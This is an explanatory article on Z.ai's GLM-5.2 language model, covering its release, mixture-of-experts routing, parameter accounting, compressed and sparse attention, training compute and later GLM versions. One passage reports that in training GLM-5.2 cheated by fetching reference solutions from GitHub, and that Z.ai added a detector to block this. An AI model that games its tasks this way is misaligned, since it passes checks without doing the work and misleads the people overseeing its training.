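# GLM-5.2: architecture, scale and licensing

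## What GLM-5.2 is and the terms needed to describe it

GLM-5.2 is a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The Beijing company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released it in June 2026. Its input and output are text, divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at a time, is 1,048,576. The model has about 753 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Only about 40 billion of them are used for each token, because the model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through a few of many parallel sub-networks. Z.ai designed GLM-5.2 for programming and for agents, systems in which a model runs commands and uses the results to choose the next step, sometimes for hours. The model has open weights, which anyone may download under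 the permissive MIT license.

Z.ai released the model in two steps, starting on Saturday 13 June with subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan, its paid service for programmers. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, found the weekend launch unusual and interpreted it as an attempt to take advantage of researchers' irritation with the American company Anthropic over undisclosed safeguards in its new model, Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, reports that Anthropic had withdrawn that model the day before the launch to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign users.

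Z.ai then released the weights and a launch post, *GLM-5.2: Built for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), on 16 June, though the copy of the post on the model-hosting site Hugging Face is dated 17 June. A model card from the chip maker NVIDIA, *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview*, also gives 16 June for the weights. By 17 June developers could use the model through Z.ai's API, a paid service that connects their software to the model, and through eight outside hosts named in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

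### The GLM models before and after it

GLM-5.2 is Z.ai's third release at the same size, after GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Z.ai's repository page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists all three models at 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Z.ai roughly doubled the total number of parameters, raised the number active for each token by only a quarter, and increased the training text from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens. Z.ai also added DeepSeek Sparse Attention to GLM-5, which reduces the computation needed for the most demanding step in processing long texts.

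| Model | Appeared | Parameters (total / active) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 billion / 32 billion | |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | Larger network, more training text, sparse attention |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | Stronger at long programming tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | Context window of one million tokens, up from 200,000 |
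| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | same base model as GLM-5.2 | New post-training only |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | unpublished at rollout | Looped transformer, accepts images |

Z.ai's headline figure for the family is 744 billion parameters. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.2's released files contain exactly 753,329,940,480, about 1.3 percent more.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, differs from GLM-5.2 only in post-training, the late stage that shapes a general text predictor into an assistant or agent. Z.ai has published the weights of both models, but GLM-5.2 has the MIT license, while GLM-5.3 has a license specific to that model, according to Z.ai's model page *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.4 differs more because it is a looped transformer, which runs a group of processing stages several times for each token, deepening the network without adding parameters. Subscribers received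 GLM-5.4 on 23 November, with image input and a one-million-token context window, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Z.ai's plan to open the weights after "necessary safety hardening". The API followed on 2 December at the previous model's price, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

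### Its standing in June and since

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. On 17 June it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on version 4.1 of the index, the highest of any open-weight model. Three other Chinese models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, scored 44, 44 and 43. GLM-5.1, which is the same size as GLM-5.2, scored 11 points lower. Some of the gain may come from longer work on each problem, since GLM-5.2 produced 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. The cost per task rose from about $0.25 to $0.46.

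GLM-5.2 ranked third among the models then available in DeepLearning.AI's comparison, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55. The ranking excluded the suspended Claude Fable 5. Lambert gave little weight to benchmarks and more to use. He called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent inside a coding tool, a threshold he associated with Claude Opus 4.5, released 204 days earlier.

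Newer models have passed GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, level with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026. When Moonshot announced that model in October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to take the lead. Moonshot published the weights in early November. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also far larger than GLM-5.2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, according to Moonshot material cited by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

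The index scores of these models are not all directly comparable because they come from different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model 55 on version 4.3.2, while its predecessor scored 60 on an earlier version. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis replaced tests with newer ones, including moving from edition 2.1 to 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Raschka therefore used Artificial Analysis' separate Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, and 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

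### How a transformer processes text

GLM-5.2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. If it is given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the old cabinet", and each of the six words is one token, it first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 6,144 numbers. It looks these vectors up in a table with one row for each of the 154,880 tokens in its vocabulary, so the table alone holds 154,880 × 6,144 parameters, or about 950 million. The six vectors then pass through 78 layers, one after another. The model converts the vector that comes out of the last layer for "cabinet", the final token, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token, perhaps "are".

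Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. The sentence needs "are" and not "is", and the word that settles this is "keys", four places before "cabinet". For each token, the layer multiplies the token's vector by learned weights to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of "cabinet" with the keys of all six tokens. Each comparison yields a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

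score of token i: sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

share of token i: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output: Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the query. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "keys" scores 2, "old" scores 1 and the other four tokens score 0. In the output for "cabinet", "keys" then gets 52 percent of the weight, "old" gets 19 percent and each of the others gets 7 percent. Every layer of GLM-5.2 has 64 parallel units, called heads, which each make such comparisons with their own learned weights.

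The feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights, applies a simple fixed rule to the results and multiplies again. In the first three layers of GLM-5.2, all tokens go through the same network. In the other 75, the mixture of experts replaces it. The amount of computation in this step is proportional to the number of tokens.

The work of attention grows faster than that. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so plain attention takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 comparisons for six tokens and 78 for twelve. For n tokens the number is n(n + 1)/2, so doubling a long text roughly quadruples the work. At GLM-5.1's limit of 200,000 tokens, plain attention would take about 20 billion comparisons for each head in each layer. At GLM-5.2's limit, which is 5.2 times as long, it would take about 550 billion, or 27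 times as many. GLM-5.2 avoids most of this work because its attention draws on at most 2,048 selected tokens for each new one.

The model generates its answer one token at a time. Once the software has picked "are", the text has seven tokens and the model must predict an eighth. The keys and values of the first six are the same as before, because no token draws on later ones. The software therefore keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, and computes a new query, key and value only for "are". If the full answer is "are missing again", plain attention with a cache needs 21 comparisons for the prompt, 7 more after "are" and 8 more after "missing", 36 in all. Without a cache, the model would process the whole text again for each new token, which would take 21 + 28 + 36 = 85 comparisons and repeat the feed-forward work. The cache takes up memory, because every token adds an entry in every layer.

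A model processes the prompt in the prefill phase and generates the answer in the decode phase. In prefill, all the tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process many at once, and its arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. In decode, each token depends on the one before it, so the model generates them in sequence. At every step the chip must read the active weights and the cache from memory, and this transfer usually limits the speed.

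Z.ai also prices input and output separately. A million input tokens cost $1.40, or $0.26 if they are cached from an earlier request, and a million output tokens cost $4.40. The decode phase matters a great deal for GLM-5.2 because the model produces so much reasoning before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' tests, it produced 43,000 tokens per task, of which 37,000 were reasoning. At the 103 tokens per second that DeepLearning.AI lists, generating that output takes about seven minutes.

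### What outsiders can check

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can count its parameters without relying on Z.ai's figure, and can look up the number of layers, the vector length, the vocabulary size and the position limit in the configuration file. The main version stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights should take up about 1.5 trillion bytes. The position limit is the length of the longest text the model is set up to accept, but it doesn't show how well the model uses text near that limit. Z.ai reports 40 billion active parameters, and anyone can approximately recompute that figure from the configuration file.

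Test scores start out as claims by the company, and open weights let others repeat the tests. On four that both reported, Artificial Analysis came close to Z.ai:

| Test | Z.ai | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0 | 78 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.2 | 89 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 40.5 | 40 |
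| CritPt (research problems in physics) | 20.9 | 21 |

Testers may use different settings, so differences of up to three points are unsurprising, and the agreement makes the scores that Z.ai alone produced somewhat more credible. Z.ai published results from outside evaluators for three tests of long programming and research tasks: FrontierSWE, PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon.

Z.ai's account of how it trained the model is harder to confirm, because the weights don't show, for example, whether GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. DeepLearning.AI summarises Z.ai's description of parts of the later training, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The attempts ran so long that the team split them into pieces and changed how it scored them. GLM-5.2 also cheated more often than GLM-5.1, for instance by fetching reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub,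 so the team added a filter and a second language model to detect and block this. The cheating is unflattering to Z.ai, which is a reason to believe the company's report of it.

DeepLearning.AI lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. NVIDIA's model card gives the amount of training text as "more than 1 trillion tokens" and marks the fields for how Z.ai collected and labelled it "not applicable". Other developers also commonly leave this information out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without the data, outsiders can run and modify GLM-5.2, but they cannot reproduce it from scratch or check whether its training text contains the questions they test it on.

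## How 753 billion parameters become 40 billion per token

Nearly 98 percent of GLM-5.2's parameters are in its experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In each of the 75 mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, a small module called the router selects 8 of 256 experts for the token. One additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token. The other 248 experts take up memory but are not used for that token. This design let Z.ai double the stored size of its model with GLM-5 while adding far less to the computation per token.

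### How the router picks experts

SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* lists the router's settings from the configuration file. They match the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. For each expert, the router has a learned vector of 6,144 numbers, as long as the token's own vector. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. The full procedure has four steps:

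score of expert i: sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−u · eᵢ))

selection: the eight experts with the largest sᵢ + bᵢ

weight of a selected expert: gᵢ = 2.5 × sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

output: y = E₀(u) + Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(u)

Here u is the token's vector, eᵢ is the router's vector for expert i, and bᵢ is a balancing bias, a small number attached to each expert. Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i, and E₀(u) is the output of the shared expert. Both sums run over only the eight selected experts.

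Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seven places are filled and the eighth will go to either expert A or expert B. Expert A scores 0.60 and has a bias of −0.05, which gives 0.55. Expert B scores 0.57 and has a bias of +0.02, which gives 0.59, so B gets the place. Each selected expert's weight is then calculated from the scores without the biases. If the eight selected experts' scores add up to 4, B's weight is 2.5 × 0.57 / 4, or about 0.36.

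The weights of the eight routed experts always add up to 2.5, while the shared expert has a fixed weight of 1. Without the factor of 2.5, the routed experts together would have only as much weight as the shared one.

The bias is meant to spread tokens across the experts. Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which improve with the extra training and attract still more tokens, while the rest learn little. The imbalance also wastes hardware, because developers distribute the experts over many chips, and every chip must wait for the busiest one. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty can make the model's predictions worse.

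DeepSeek's method adjusts the biases instead. According to *MoE 路由* ("MoE routing"), an unsigned Chinese guide that draws on DeepSeek's report, the training software counts the tokens each expert receives in a training step. It then lowers the bias of every expert that received more than the average and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer, by a fixed amount (0.001 in DeepSeek-V3). The bias affects only which experts are selected, so a popular expert that is still selected keeps its full weight in the output.

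After training, the biases are constants stored with the other weights. The settings on Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3*, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2, include a score-correction entry for the router. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty against imbalance within a single text. Z.ai has not published the size of its own adjustments or how evenly GLM-5.2 distributes work among its experts.

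In each GLM-5.2 expert layer, a token can use any eight of the 256 experts, which allows about 410 trillion combinations. DeepSeek-V3 also had 256 experts, but it divided them into eight groups and let each token use experts from only four, which limited the traffic between machines. Mixtral 8x22B, an earlier open-weight model, has eight large experts per layer and uses two for each token, which allows 28 combinations. Having many small experts lets each one specialise more narrowly, though the number of combinations doesn't show how many are useful.

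The router in each layer makes its own selection, so a token passes through 600 of the model's 19,200 routed experts. The next token may use a largely different set, and a long text can soon involve most of the experts. All of them therefore have to remain available, even though each token uses few of them.

### Where 744 and 753 billion come from

An expert is a small feed-forward network with three tables of weights. Two each turn the token's 6,144 numbers into 2,048. The expert applies a fixed nonlinear function to one of the results, then multiplies the two entry by entry. The third table turns the product back into 6,144 numbers. One expert therefore has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37,748,736 parameters.

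Each MoE layer has about 9.87 billion parameters. Its 257 experts, including the shared one, account for 9.70 billion of them, attention for 165 million and the router for 1.6 million.

Each of the first three layers has a dense feed-forward network, which all tokens share. It has 226 million parameters and a width of 12,288, equal to that of six experts. An MoE layer runs nine experts for each token, so it does 1.5 times as much feed-forward work per token as a dense layer, but it stores 43 times as many feed-forward parameters.

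The configuration file gives enough dimensions to work out the whole model:

| Part | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 75 layers | 727.61 | 25.48 |
| Attention in 78 layers | 12.87 | 12.87 |
| Dense networks in 3 layers | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Routers | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Indexers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Main model | 743.38 | 40.30 |
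| Multi-token prediction (MTP) layer | 9.95 | not counted |
| All released weights | 753.33 | |

The indexers are small modules that select which earlier tokens the attention reads. The MTP layer, which drafts upcoming tokens for the main model to check, is essentially a 76th MoE layer with its own attention and indexer, plus a matrix of 75 million parameters that merges two vectors into one. With the small normalisation weights included, the sum is exactly 753,329,940,480 parameters, the number SemiAnalysis reports for the released files.

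So the two published parameter counts differ mainly in whether they include the MTP layer. NVIDIA (2026) gives 753 billion on its trial page for the model and 744 billion in its software catalogue.

The main model's 743.38 billion parameters round to 743 billion, not the headline 744 billion. The headline figure probably comes from GLM-5. Z.ai introduced indexer sharing with GLM-5.2, so only 21 of its 78 main layers have an indexer, and the other layers reuse the results from those 21. If GLM-5 has the same dimensions but an indexer in every layer, its main model has 743.9 billion parameters, which rounds to 744 billion.

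### The 40 billion in use

The figure of 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai's repository page and is consistent with the 40.3 billion in the table above. SemiAnalysis found no active-parameter figure in Z.ai's launch post or in the text that accompanies the weights.

Most of the reduction comes from the experts. Each has 37.7 million parameters, and nine run in each of 75 layers, so a token uses 9 × 75 × 37.7 million = 25.5 billion of the 727.6 billion expert parameters. The input vocabulary table accounts for a small part of the reduction, because the model reads only one row of it to get the token's vector. The model uses the entire output table to give every possible next token a probability.

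Attention has less than 2 percent of the stored parameters but 32 percent of those used per token, because every token goes through all of it. This limits further savings on experts, since each token would use about 17.6 billion parameters even if no routed expert ran.

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 81 billion arithmetic operations, not counting comparisons between tokens. If all 256 routed experts ran, it would take about 1.5 trillion.

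A modified version of the model gives some indication of how much the large pool of experts contributes. *GLM-5.2-504B* describes removing 88 of the 256 routed experts from each MoE layer, about 249 billion parameters in all, and then retraining the routers. On the programming benchmark Aider Polyglot, it reports unchanged scores in JavaScript and Java, losses of 2.5 to 3.4 points in Python, Go and Rust, and a gain of 3.9 points in C++. The percentages fit sets of 26 to 49 problems per language, so each gain or loss corresponds to a single problem.

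Removing a third of the experts therefore made almost no difference to the results of this test. The removed experts could include some that matter for rarer subjects or languages, and a programming benchmark would not reveal that loss.

### More experts, fewer layers

Z.ai enlarged GLM-5 by increasing the number of experts to 256, while reducing the number of layers to limit communication between chips, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026).

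No single chip can store all the experts, so developers spread them over many chips. At each MoE layer, the software sends a copy of the token's vector to every chip that has one of the eight selected experts, then collects the results. With 16-bit numbers, a vector takes 12,288 bytes. If the experts are on eight other chips, the eight transfers out and eight back total about 197,000 bytes per layer, or 14.7 million bytes per token over 75 layers. Each exchange also adds a delay, because the next layer can't start until the results arrive.

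Adding experts to a layer increases the stored parameters but not this traffic, because each token still goes to eight experts. Adding a layer requires another exchange for every token and adds about half a billion active parameters. The drawback of fewer layers is that the model has fewer successive steps for processing each token.

The technical report gives the reduced number of layers as 80, but GLM-5.2 has 78, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 (MoE + DSA)* lists 78 for both earlier versions. Including the MTP layer brings the count only to 79. *MoE 路由* concludes that Z.ai removed two layers when it made GLM-5.2. But with two more MoE layers, GLM-5 would have had about 764 billion parameters, 20 billion more than Z.ai announced. The 80 may be rounded or left over from an earlier plan.

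### An estimate of the training compute

The active parameters also determine most of the cost of training. A common rule puts the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, at six for each active parameter and each training token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that produce the prediction. The other four are the work of calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards, which takes about twice as much. For GLM-5 this gives

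6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

The same rule gives 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for GLM-4.5, which had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens. Training GLM-5 therefore took about 55 percent more computation, although it has twice as many total parameters. A dense model with 744 billion parameters would have needed 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train on the same text as GLM-5, almost nineteen times as much computation.

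The rule leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. During the main stage of training, which covered 27 trillion tokens, Z.ai used texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. At that length the comparisons add roughly 13 percent, which would bring the estimate to 7.7 × 10²⁴. The remaining 1.5 trillion tokens came from mid-training, a later stage in which Z.ai extended the texts to 200,000 tokens, and there the comparisons would have taken considerably more computation. The estimate should be accurate to within a factor of two, but checking whether the model exceeds an exact limit, such as those in some laws, would require Z.ai's own records.

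All of this describes GLM-5. NVIDIA describes GLM-5.2 as a development of GLM-5.1, and Z.ai has not disclosed how much more training GLM-5.2 received than GLM-5. NVIDIA's catalogue attributes the 28.5 trillion tokens to the whole GLM-5 series, while NVIDIA's other page lists the amount for GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. By the simple rule, each further trillion tokens would add about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 3.5 percent. The model also generated attempts at long tasks during its later training, and no published figure covers the computation this took.

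### The size of other models

GLM-5.2 is large for an open-weight model of 2026, but far from the largest. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost four times as many parameters and uses 2.6 times as many per token. It is also sparser, meaning that it uses a smaller share of its parameters per token (3.7 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 9 percent for GLM-4.5).

DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models that GLM-5.2 overtook in June, also uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. *MoE 路由* lists 384 routed experts per layer, of which each token uses six. That is 1.6 percent, half the share in GLM-5.2. However, each expert is 1.5 times as wide, so the six together do slightly more work than eight of GLM-5.2's would at the same vector length.

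A model's size alone is a poor guide to its performance. Z.ai improved its model from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, and again to GLM-5.3, without adding experts.

### GLM-5.4 runs some layers twice

A mixture of experts lets a model store more without a matching increase in computation per token. Z.ai did the reverse with GLM-5.4, a looped transformer that does more computation per token without storing more. According to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026), Z.ai argues that large software projects, mechanical design and long chains of reasoning need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge.

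The idea dates back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and Z.ai is not the only company returning to it. Willison points to Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times. The American company Thinking Machines Lab announced that model three days before GLM-5.4.

Looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary models with the same training budget. Z.ai therefore started from the finished GLM-5 base model and converted it into a looped model through further training. In GLM-5.4, the first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice and the last 24 run once. A token goes through 106 layers, though the model stores only 78.

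If the layers have the same dimensions as in GLM-5.2, the second pass adds about 14 billion parameter uses per token, which raises the work by 35 percent, to the equivalent of about 54 billion active parameters. All 28 repeated layers are MoE layers, so the second pass should also add 28 exchanges between chips, unless Z.ai has found a way to avoid them. Z.ai reduced this kind of communication when it gave GLM-5 fewer layers.

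Z.ai had to solve three problems to make the second pass work:

- The numbers in the token's vector grew from one pass to the next, so the later layers received inputs unlike any from their training. Z.ai added a gate, which decides for each token and each pass how much of the new result to write into the vector. After training, the first pass made cautious changes and the second made its changes in full. On harder tokens, the first pass changed more.
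- Each pass would normally need its own KV cache. For 28 of 78 layers, that would enlarge the cache by about 36 percent. In GLM-5.4 the second pass reuses the cache entries from the first and adds its own for only the latest 128 tokens.
- The model would also have had to select again which earlier tokens to read. Z.ai found that reusing the selection from the first pass worked almost as well.

The evidence that looping helps comes from a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Z.ai trained it with and without the loop, and the looped version scored higher on all five published tests:

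| Test | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

The looped version also produced 2 to 15 percent fewer tokens, mostly because its reasoning was shorter. Z.ai interprets this as some of the reasoning moving from the written text into the additional pass. Maier finds this plausible but notes that the extra training could have had the same effect, since the looped version received about ten percent more training compute. Ten percent more training would not normally produce gains of this size, so the loop probably accounts for most of them. However, the test used a weak model. The ordinary version solved an average of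 about six of the thirty AIME problems and the looped one about nine, and the loop may help less in a model that already solves nearly all of them.

*智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026) reports that Z.ai's launch statement placed the full GLM-5.4 model at the level of models with two to three trillion parameters. Z.ai repeated the claim when it opened the API, according to IT之家. The announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model. In comparisons with GLM-5.3 published in Z.ai's developer documentation, GLM-5.4 won 51.1 percent, tied 25.7 percent and lost 23.1 percent. Z.ai doesn't say what the tasks were, how many there were or how the results were judged.

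Beating GLM-5.3 also can't prove that a model equals others three or four times as large. The claim is hard to make precise in any case, because models of the same size can differ as much as GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 do. An independent comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is in the size range Z.ai names, would be a reasonable check.

Early user reports are mixed. Willison asked GLM-5.4 to draw a pelican on a bicycle, his usual informal test, and found the results similar in quality to GLM-5.3's. In early coding tests that Maier cites, GLM-5.4 at its highest effort setting took about four times as long as a competing model. Z.ai acknowledges that the model tends to reflect and correct itself at great length, but says this improves the results.

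Z.ai's next step is to let the number of passes vary, so that harder tokens get more of them. On the day it released GLM-5.4, it also announced that its next model would be significantly larger, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

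## How the model compresses and selects what it attends to

As a text gets longer, the KV cache grows and the chip has to read and process more entries for each new token. GLM-5.2 addresses each problem with a method inherited from GLM-5. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) makes the entries smaller, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) limits how many of them each new token attends to. DeepSeek developed both methods. Z.ai modified MLA but adopted DSA largely unchanged.

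### A short vector instead of keys and values

Each layer of GLM-5.2 has 64 attention heads, and each head's keys and values contain 256 numbers each. Plain attention would store 64 × (256 + 256) = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores 576, about 57 times fewer.

In MLA, the model multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix to produce a shorter vector. Each head uses its own learned matrices to turn this compressed vector into a key and a value. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the cache needs to hold only the compressed vector and a small additional key that carries the token's position. For GLM-5.2, SemiAnalysis lists 512 numbers for the compressed vector and 64 for the position key.

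compressed vector: c = Dh

position key: r = Rh, rotated by an angle that depends on the token's position

key of head j: Kⱼc, followed by r

value of head j: Vⱼc

Here h is the token's vector of 6,144 numbers, and D, R, Kⱼ and Vⱼ are learned matrices. Kⱼ turns the 512 compressed numbers into 192. These 192 numbers and the 64 numbers of the position key, which all heads share, make up the head's key of 256.

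Rebuilding the keys and values of every earlier token at each step would take a great deal of computation. In the decode phase, the model avoids this by multiplying in a different order. If q is the part of a head's query that it compares with Kⱼc, then

q · (Kⱼc) = (Kⱼᵀq) · c.

The left side expands every stored vector, while the right side converts the query once and compares it directly with the stored vectors. For the values, the head can similarly average the compressed vectors first and then apply Vⱼ to the result. The position key must stay separate because its rotation differs from token to token, so no single conversion of the query would work for all tokens.

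MLA compresses each token separately. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also merge groups of neighbouring tokens into shared cache entries, which can make predictions depend on where the group boundaries fall. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) describes a test of 64 inputs for which a model should rank the token "8" above "32". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reversed the order for 28 inputs, in a periodic pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which uses MLA without merging, reversed it for four and showed no such pattern. The two models also differ in training and in the software that ran them, so merging may not explain the whole difference.

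### Z.ai's changes to MLA

When Z.ai first tried MLA, it performed worse than grouped-query attention (GQA), an older way of shrinking the cache by having several heads share the same keys and values. Z.ai traced the problem to its optimizer, Muon, which calculates how much to change each weight in a training step. Muon orthogonalises the change to each weight matrix, which roughly means making the change equally strong in every direction. In the GLM-4.5 recipe, Z.ai orthogonalised the changes to large matrices that each covered all the heads.

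Z.ai's solution, Muon Split, cuts these matrices into one piece per head and orthogonalises each piece separately, so different heads can change at different rates. According to the technical report *GLM-5*, the attention scores also stayed stable throughout pre-training without capping.

Z.ai also gave the model fewer, wider heads. MLA saves memory during decoding, but each comparison takes 576 multiplications, compared with 128 in GQA. DeepSeek chose the number of heads in DeepSeek-V3 to match the balance between arithmetic and memory speed on one NVIDIA chip, the H800. Z.ai considered that number unsuitable for other hardware, and it has adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms.

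It therefore widened each head from 192 to 256 numbers and removed a third of the heads. Since GLM-5.2 has 64, the original design must have had 96. In decode, each comparison takes 576 multiplications regardless of head width, so having a third fewer heads reduces the work by a third. In training and prefill, where the model does expand the keys and values, the wider heads roughly offset the savings from having fewer of them.

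Z.ai compared the designs on tests of reading comprehension (RACE), mixed reasoning (BBH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). GQA-8 is grouped-query attention with eight groups, and MLA-256 is the version of multi-head latent attention with wider heads.

| Design | Numbers cached per token and layer | RACE | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-8 | 2,048 | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
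| MLA | 576 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA with Muon Split | 576 | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| MLA-256 with Muon Split | 576 | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

The technical report concludes that Muon Split brings MLA up to the level of GQA-8. The final design reaches that level on RACE and GSM8K, but scores 2.0 points lower than GQA-8 on BBH and 1.9 lower on HumanEval. The HumanEval gap amounts to only about three of 164 problems. BBH has more than 6,000 questions, so its gap is less likely to be due to chance. Z.ai accepted a small loss, at least on BBH, in exchange for a cache 28 percent the size of GQA-8's.

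### How the indexer selects 2,048 tokens

With DSA, the indexer first estimates which earlier tokens matter to the new one, and the 64 heads then read only those. The abbreviation stands for DeepSeek Sparse Attention, though some web pages expand it wrongly. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method, and *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long texts, lists the sizes in GLM-5.2. The procedure has five steps:

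1. The indexer computes a key of 128 numbers for each token and stores it next to the MLA entry.
2. For a new token, it computes 32 queries, one for each of its own small heads, and a weight for each query.
3. It compares all 32 queries with the key of every earlier token and combines the results into one score per token.
4. The software keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
5. The 64 main heads run ordinary MLA attention on those 2,048 entries.

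The score of an earlier token s for the new token t is

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ),

where qⱼ is the query of indexer head j, wⱼ is its weight and kₛ is the key of token s. The sum runs over the 32 heads. DeepSeek chose the function max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero, because it is fast to compute.

In the sentence about the old cabinet, an indexer with only two heads, weighted 0.6 and 0.2, might get comparisons of 4 and −3 for "keys". Negative results become zero, so the poor match in the second head does not lower the score, which is 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. If the comparisons for "old" are 1 and 2, its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0. If the model could keep only one of the two tokens, it would keep "keys".

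The indexer's scores determine only which tokens the model attends to. The main heads then compute their own attention weights for those tokens. All 64 heads use the same selection, and in GLM-5.2 up to four layers share it. An indexer has about 9.4 million parameters, compared with 165 million for the attention it selects tokens for.

For texts of up to 2,048 tokens, DSA selects every token, so it gives the same result as plain attention. At 131,072 tokens (128K), the model attends to one token in 64, and at GLM-5.2's limit, one in 512. DSA makes a new selection for each new token, so a token skipped at one step can be chosen later. The software therefore has to keep every token in the cache, so DSA doesn't make the cache smaller.

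DSA selects individual tokens, and part of its computation remains quadratic. *Look, Recite, Then Answer* (2025), a paper on image-reading models, incorrectly describes DSA as selecting blocks of tokens and making attention computation linear.

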